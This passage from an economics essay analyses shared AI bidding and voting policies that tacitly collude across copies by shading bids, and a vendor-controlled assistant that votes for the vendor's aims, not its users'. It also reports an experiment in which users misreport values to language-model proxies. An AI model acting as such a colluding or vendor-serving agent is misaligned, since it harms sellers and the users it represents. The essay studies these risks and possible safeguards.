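where $\pi(\theta_K)$ lists the copies' reports. A policy-level deviation pays if $U_K(\pi)$ is higher than under honest reporting. If the users have the same prospects before they learn their types, each of them then gains on average.

A change to a shared policy differs from a coalition's deviation in two ways. First, coalition members know one another's types and can choose a different lie for every profile, while a copy of the AI cannot tell whether another copy's user values the object more. In this respect, a shared policy is weaker than a coalition. Second, a coalition's lie violates group strategy-proofness only if no member loses at that profile, while a shared policy may cost a user money on one day if it earns more on others. A mechanism can therefore be group strategy-proof and still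 be vulnerable to a change of policy.

Unless a source is named, the results about copies below are direct calculations, not published theorems.

### Two copies in a second-price auction

Two copies and an honest outsider bid in a second-price auction, and all three values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each copy bids $s$ times its user's value, with $s\le1$. Let $M$ be the higher and $m$ the lower of the two users' values, and let $w$ be the outsider's. The copy with value $M$ wins if $w<sM$ and pays $sm$ or $w$, whichever is higher. Averaged over $w$, the copies' joint payoff is

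$$\int_0^{sM}\big(M-\max\{sm,w\}\big)\,dw\;=\;sM^2-\frac{s^2(M^2+m^2)}{2}.$$

The average of $M^2$ is $\tfrac12$ and that of $m^2$ is $\tfrac16$, so the expected joint payoff is

$$\frac s2-\frac{s^2}{3}.$$

The copies' combined expected profit is highest when each bids $s=\tfrac34$ of its value. If the policy may use any increasing formula, the best bid for a value of $v$ is $v^2$. A copy with a low value is probably the lower bidder of the two, so its bid mainly affects the price the other copy pays, and it should bid a smaller fraction of its value.

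| Copies' behaviour | Copies' joint payoff | Outsider's payoff | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bids | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.500 |
| Bid ¾ of value | 0.188 | 0.141 | 0.406 |
| Bid the square of the value | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.367 |
| Share their values, and only the higher bids | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.417 |

The honest outsider gains more from the shading than the two copies do together. The seller earns less when the copies cannot share their values than when they form a fully informed ring, because the ring withdraws only the bid that its other member would have beaten and keeps its remaining bid honest. Copies that see only their own values have to shade every bid, including the one that sets the price when the outsider wins.

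*On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the informed version in repeated advertising auctions. A third party manages several advertisers' bidding algorithms and allows a bid only from the one with the highest value. The algorithms maximise the value they win without spending more than that value in total, so they tend to overbid. If members' values come from the same distribution and the group's second-highest value exceeds the outside bid often enough, coordination raises every member's average profit. If the distributions differ, the group still gains under slightly stronger assumptions, but an individual member may not.

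Slight shading is profitable beyond this example, whenever values vary continuously and two copies have some chance of making the two highest bids. If the copies lower their bids by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, they save about $\varepsilon m$ whenever the lower copy's bid sets the other's price. They lose an auction they should have won only if $w$ lies within $\varepsilon M$ of $M$, which is unlikely, and they then miss only a small profit. In the example, the gain is $\varepsilon/6$ and the loss is $\varepsilon^2/3$, so a 1% cut gains about 0.0017 and loses about 0.00003.

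With ten copies and no outsider, nothing limits how far the copies shade their bids. If every copy bids the same tiny fraction of its user's value, the user with the highest value still wins, so the allocation is efficient, but the price is close to zero. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.818 to almost nothing, and each user's average payoff rises tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.091.

### Would users keep such a policy?

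Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, so a user who can override the policy should do so. The table shows one user's average payoff in the example with two copies.

| | Other copy bids ¾ of value | Other copy bids honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **User keeps the ¾ policy** | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| **User bids honestly** | 0.108 | 0.083 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both users do better if both copies shade their bids than if neither does, but each can gain by switching off the shading in their own copy. The incentive to do so is much larger in the auction with ten copies. A user who bids honestly against nine tiny bids wins almost every time and pays almost nothing, which raises their average payoff from 0.091 to 0.5.

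If the policy relies on what a user tells it, the user may be able to change its action by misreporting, without overriding it. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when people should describe themselves honestly to a proxy, such as a bidding program, that acts for them. With the other proxies' behaviour held fixed, the most a user can gain by misreporting is the difference in payoff between the best action that any report would produce and the action that the honest report produces. Honesty is optimal exactly when the proxy is loyal, meaning that the honest report already produces the best of these actions for the user. The ¾ policy is not loyal. A user with a value of 0.6 can make it bid 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

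Dube also proves that if a restriction on a proxy moves an honest user's action away from their best one, but leaves that best action reachable through some other report, then honesty is not optimal. A vendor who wants to enforce shading must therefore block honest bids whatever the user reports, or estimate users' values without asking them.

To test how real models behave, Dube had 25 language models bid in a first-price auction and then applied a cap that left the first 40 of each bid unchanged and cut the rest by 60%. A client with a value of 200 should bid 100, which the cap reduces to 64. If the client instead claims a value of 380, a capable model bids 190, which the cap reduces to 100. Clients of every model could gain by inflating their values.

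*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) shows that a strong cartel, whose members can pay one another and exclude new entrants, in effect re-auctions the object among its members. A weak cartel, whose members cannot pay one another, can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid.

Ten copies that know their users' values do better than a weak cartel. Their bids are tiny but in the same order as the values, so the object goes to the user who values it most, at 0.909 on average, as in a strong cartel. The users don't need to pay each other, because a user who loses one auction will win others. But if the policy has to ask users for their values, every user gains by claiming the highest value it accepts. All ten copies then submit the same bid, and the auctioneer picks a winner at random. That user values the object at only 0.5 on average, and the seller still earns almost nothing.

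### What the earlier guarantees still promise

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a shared policy can still shade its users' bids, but a user never loses by switching back to honest bidding. Strategy-proofness therefore protects the seller only to the extent that users can and do switch.

*Weak group strategy-proofness* does not prevent the shading in the second-price auction, because it applies to one profile of types at a time. Honest bidding is a strong Nash equilibrium at every profile, but not in the larger game where bidders choose their strategies before learning their values.

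Whether a shared policy can gain by misreporting under the median rules on a line depends on who runs it. Suppose each person's loss equals their distance from the outcome. If an odd number of people vote and all of them run the policy, it does best by reporting honestly, because the median of their preferred points always minimises their total loss.

When outsiders also take part, copies of one policy can serve their users better on average by misreporting. Suppose three copies and two outsiders set a thermostat to the median of their reports, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies' users have independent, uniform ideal points, and both outsiders always want 1, so the median is the highest of the copies' three reports. If each copy reports ¾ of its user's ideal point, the users' average distance from the outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.22. The user with the highest ideal point is worse off, so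 that user would never join a coalition to do this.

*Strong group strategy-proofness* doesn't stop a shared policy from raising its users' joint payoff by misreporting either. Suppose two users split a cost of 1 equally through a Moulin mechanism, and their values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If they bid honestly, both get the service when both value it at ½ or more, and their average joint payoff is 0.125. If the policy instead accepts the price of ½ whenever its user's value is at least ⅓, the average joint payoff rises to 0.148. For example, users with values of 0.4 and 0.9 would go without the service if they bid honestly. Under the shared policy both buy it, so the first loses 0.1 and the second gains 0.4.

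In this case the deviation reduces waste. Users get 89% of the highest possible average welfare (0.167) instead of 75%, and the provider still covers its cost. A shared policy can also improve voting on a public good. In the earlier town with three residents who value the pool at 10, suppose the pool needs seven votes and residents pay nothing if the town does not build it. If the shared policy also votes yes for residents who value the pool at 3, the town makes the efficient decision and builds it, which would not happen under honest voting. Those residents lose 1 each when the town builds, but may be among those who gain most in the next vote.

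*Coalition-proof equilibrium* disregards both the ¾ bids and the generous cost-sharing policy, because users would abandon them if they could. But software can keep bidding ¾ of its users' values without their continued agreement, so coalition-proofness is informative only if users can override the policy.

*Posted prices* keep their guarantee if the seller has enough units for everybody. No copy's answer then affects anyone else, so answering honestly for each user also maximises the joint payoff. The guarantee can fail when several buyers compete for one object. Suppose two copies, each acting for one user, can buy it for 0.5, and a lottery decides if both accept. A user who values the object at 0.51 gains little from winning, and might take it from one who values it at 0.9. The copies therefore maximise their joint payoff by accepting only for values above 0.577, which lowers the seller's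 expected revenue from 0.375 to 0.333. To avoid this, the seller would have to offer the object to only one of them, chosen in advance.

*Reserve prices* limit the seller's losses in auctions. When all ten bidders are copies of one policy, a reserve of 0.5 raises the seller's revenue from nearly zero to 0.5. The best reserve is 0.787, which yields 0.715. This is the price the seller would charge a single buyer whose value is the highest of the ten. It is similar to the group price that Wu recommends against cartels.

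### First-price auctions among AI agents

Some platforms may soon let AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, study such auctions when the highest bidder pays its own bid. Any equilibrium achieves at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the highest possible welfare. The guarantee improves if the runner-up is always a serious competitor. If at least two agents always value the prompt at $\alpha$ times the average top value or more, the bound becomes

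$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)+\frac{\alpha}{e},$$

which is 82% for $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The reason is that the runner-up would outbid any winner who paid much less than the prompt was worth to them both.

In simulations with 110 language models, Trivedi and colleagues found that the auction achieved about 99% of the optimum. They also found that winners bid an average of 12% below their values in groups of four similar chat models, and 29% below when one strong model faced three weaker ones.

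All these results assume that each agent chooses its best bid separately. Under that assumption, similar models compete hard. If the same models shared a bidding policy, the runner-up would have no reason to outbid the winner, and the proof would not apply. The analysis therefore has to distinguish between agents having similar capabilities and sharing a bidding policy.

In one of the remedies that Trivedi and colleagues propose, the platform enters a model of its own and bids exactly what the prompt is worth to it. As long as no agent bids above its value, welfare cannot fall below the platform's bid, whatever policy the other agents run and even if they don't compete with each other.

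### A vendor with its own aims

Group strategy-proofness relies on the members' own interests, so it does not limit what they could bring about if somebody else chose their reports. Suppose five office workers set the thermostat to the median of their votes, and three of them let the same AI assistant vote for them. The assistant's vendor also sells electricity. If the assistant's policy is to always report 25 degrees, so is the median. The rule is group strategy-proof because three workers who dislike 25 degrees would never vote for it, but the vendor does not share their preferences.

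A vendor can do harm even if it cares only about its clients' total profit. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) studies agencies that bid for several advertisers at once. In one example, five advertisers compete for four slots in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, and an agency represents the advertisers with the highest and third-highest values. The agency lowers the bid of the client with the third-highest value as far as it can without losing that client's slot, which reduces the platform's revenue from 96 to 86.

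The clients' right to leave limits what the agency can do. In another example, the agency represents advertisers 1, 2 and 5. It could raise their total profit from 650 to 655 by moving advertiser 2 to a worse slot, which would lower the price advertiser 1 pays. But advertiser 2 would then earn 145, less than the 150 it could earn by bidding independently while the other two stayed with the agency, so the agency leaves it where it is. Decarolis and colleagues prove that this constraint always keeps the allocation efficient in Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, although revenue still falls.

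Search engines have often instead used the generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click. Decarolis and colleagues find that strong Nash and coalition-proof equilibrium do not help predict an agency's effect in this auction, because the usual competitive equilibrium already satisfies both. Yet an agency lowers revenue at least as much as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, and can also make the allocation inefficient. When the agency lowers a client's bid, independent advertisers above that client lower theirs too. In the example with a loss of 10, this response accounts for half the loss if the agency imitates competitive bidding.

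### Remedies and their limits

Since one vendor controls many bids, a designer might treat the copies of its AI policy as one bidder with many names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) examines bids that one person submits under several identities, such as different email addresses. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by using several identities.

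False-name-proofness addresses a different problem, that of one bidder adding false identities. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) considers rules for a single object that treat bidders alike, always allocate the object and never charge a bidder who reports a value of zero. It proves that the second-price auction is the only such rule that is both strategy-proof and safe from added identities. An extra bid below the bidder's own can only raise the price, and an extra bid above it can win only at a price at or above the bidder's value. Two copies of one policy can still gain in this auction by lowering bids that real competitors would otherwise have made. Pan and colleagues note that colluders generally want different outcomes, while a person's false identities all serve the same interest.

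*Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) points out that a first-price auction also withstands added identities, but such an auction is not strategy-proof. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reports that cost-sharing mechanisms are in general not safe from false names, though many resist coalitions. Suppose two users who value a service at 9 and 5 must split its cost of 12 equally. The second refuses to pay 6, and the first then refuses to pay 12. If the first user registers twice, the cost is split three ways, at 4 per name. The first user then pays 8 for something worth 9, and the second accepts too.

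Posted prices and reserves work better, but only if the seller does not learn them from the copies' own bids. Otherwise, bidding below value today also lowers tomorrow's price. The advertising auction that Sheng and Guo designed is truthful for each bidder alone, even if its estimates are wrong. But those estimates depend on past bids, which the auction trains on, and on rivals' current bids. In one two-brand example, a bid of 61 cents from one brand raises the estimate of the other's average value from 45 to 64.7 cents. Copies that bid below their values would lower such estimates for one another.

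A platform could also limit how many participants may run the same policy. Suppose $n$ copies face $k$ honest outsiders in a second-price auction, and all values are uniform between 0 and 1. Among policies that bid a fixed share of value, the best share is

$$s=\frac{k(n+k)}{k(n+k)+n-1}.$$

The table applies this to ten bidders.

| Copies among ten bidders | Best bid as a share of value | Seller's revenue |
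|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.818 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.816 |
| 5 | 92.6% | 0.787 |
| 8 | 74.1% | 0.644 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 0.475 |
| 10 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Even a cap of one half would keep the seller's loss below 4% in this example. But a cap is hard to enforce, because a vendor can sell one policy under several brands and unrelated models can look like copies. In Dube's experiment, 17 of the 25 models, from several companies, submitted identical bids at all 25 reported values because each had found the best bid for its own client. Dividing users among several vendors does not always help either. Decarolis and colleagues find that competition between agencies sometimes restores revenue but can also leave the auction without a stable set of bids.

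The remaining remedy is to ensure that users can replace or override the policy. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of which agent to deploy as its own game, which a platform can influence by banning some agents or paying people to choose others. In their example of two bargaining parties, banning a tool that mainly strengthens one side raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47. They caution that bans require control over the available tools and may block legitimate uses, while payments require someone who can enforce them.

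In the auction with two copies, each user gains 0.014 per auction by abandoning the ¾ policy, so a platform would not have to pay anyone to leave it. Opting out is a weaker safeguard against mild shading. If both copies bid 95% of their values, each user earns 0.0038 more than if both were honest, and would gain only another 0.0006 by leaving. Few users would switch for that, so the seller would keep losing about 3% of its revenue.
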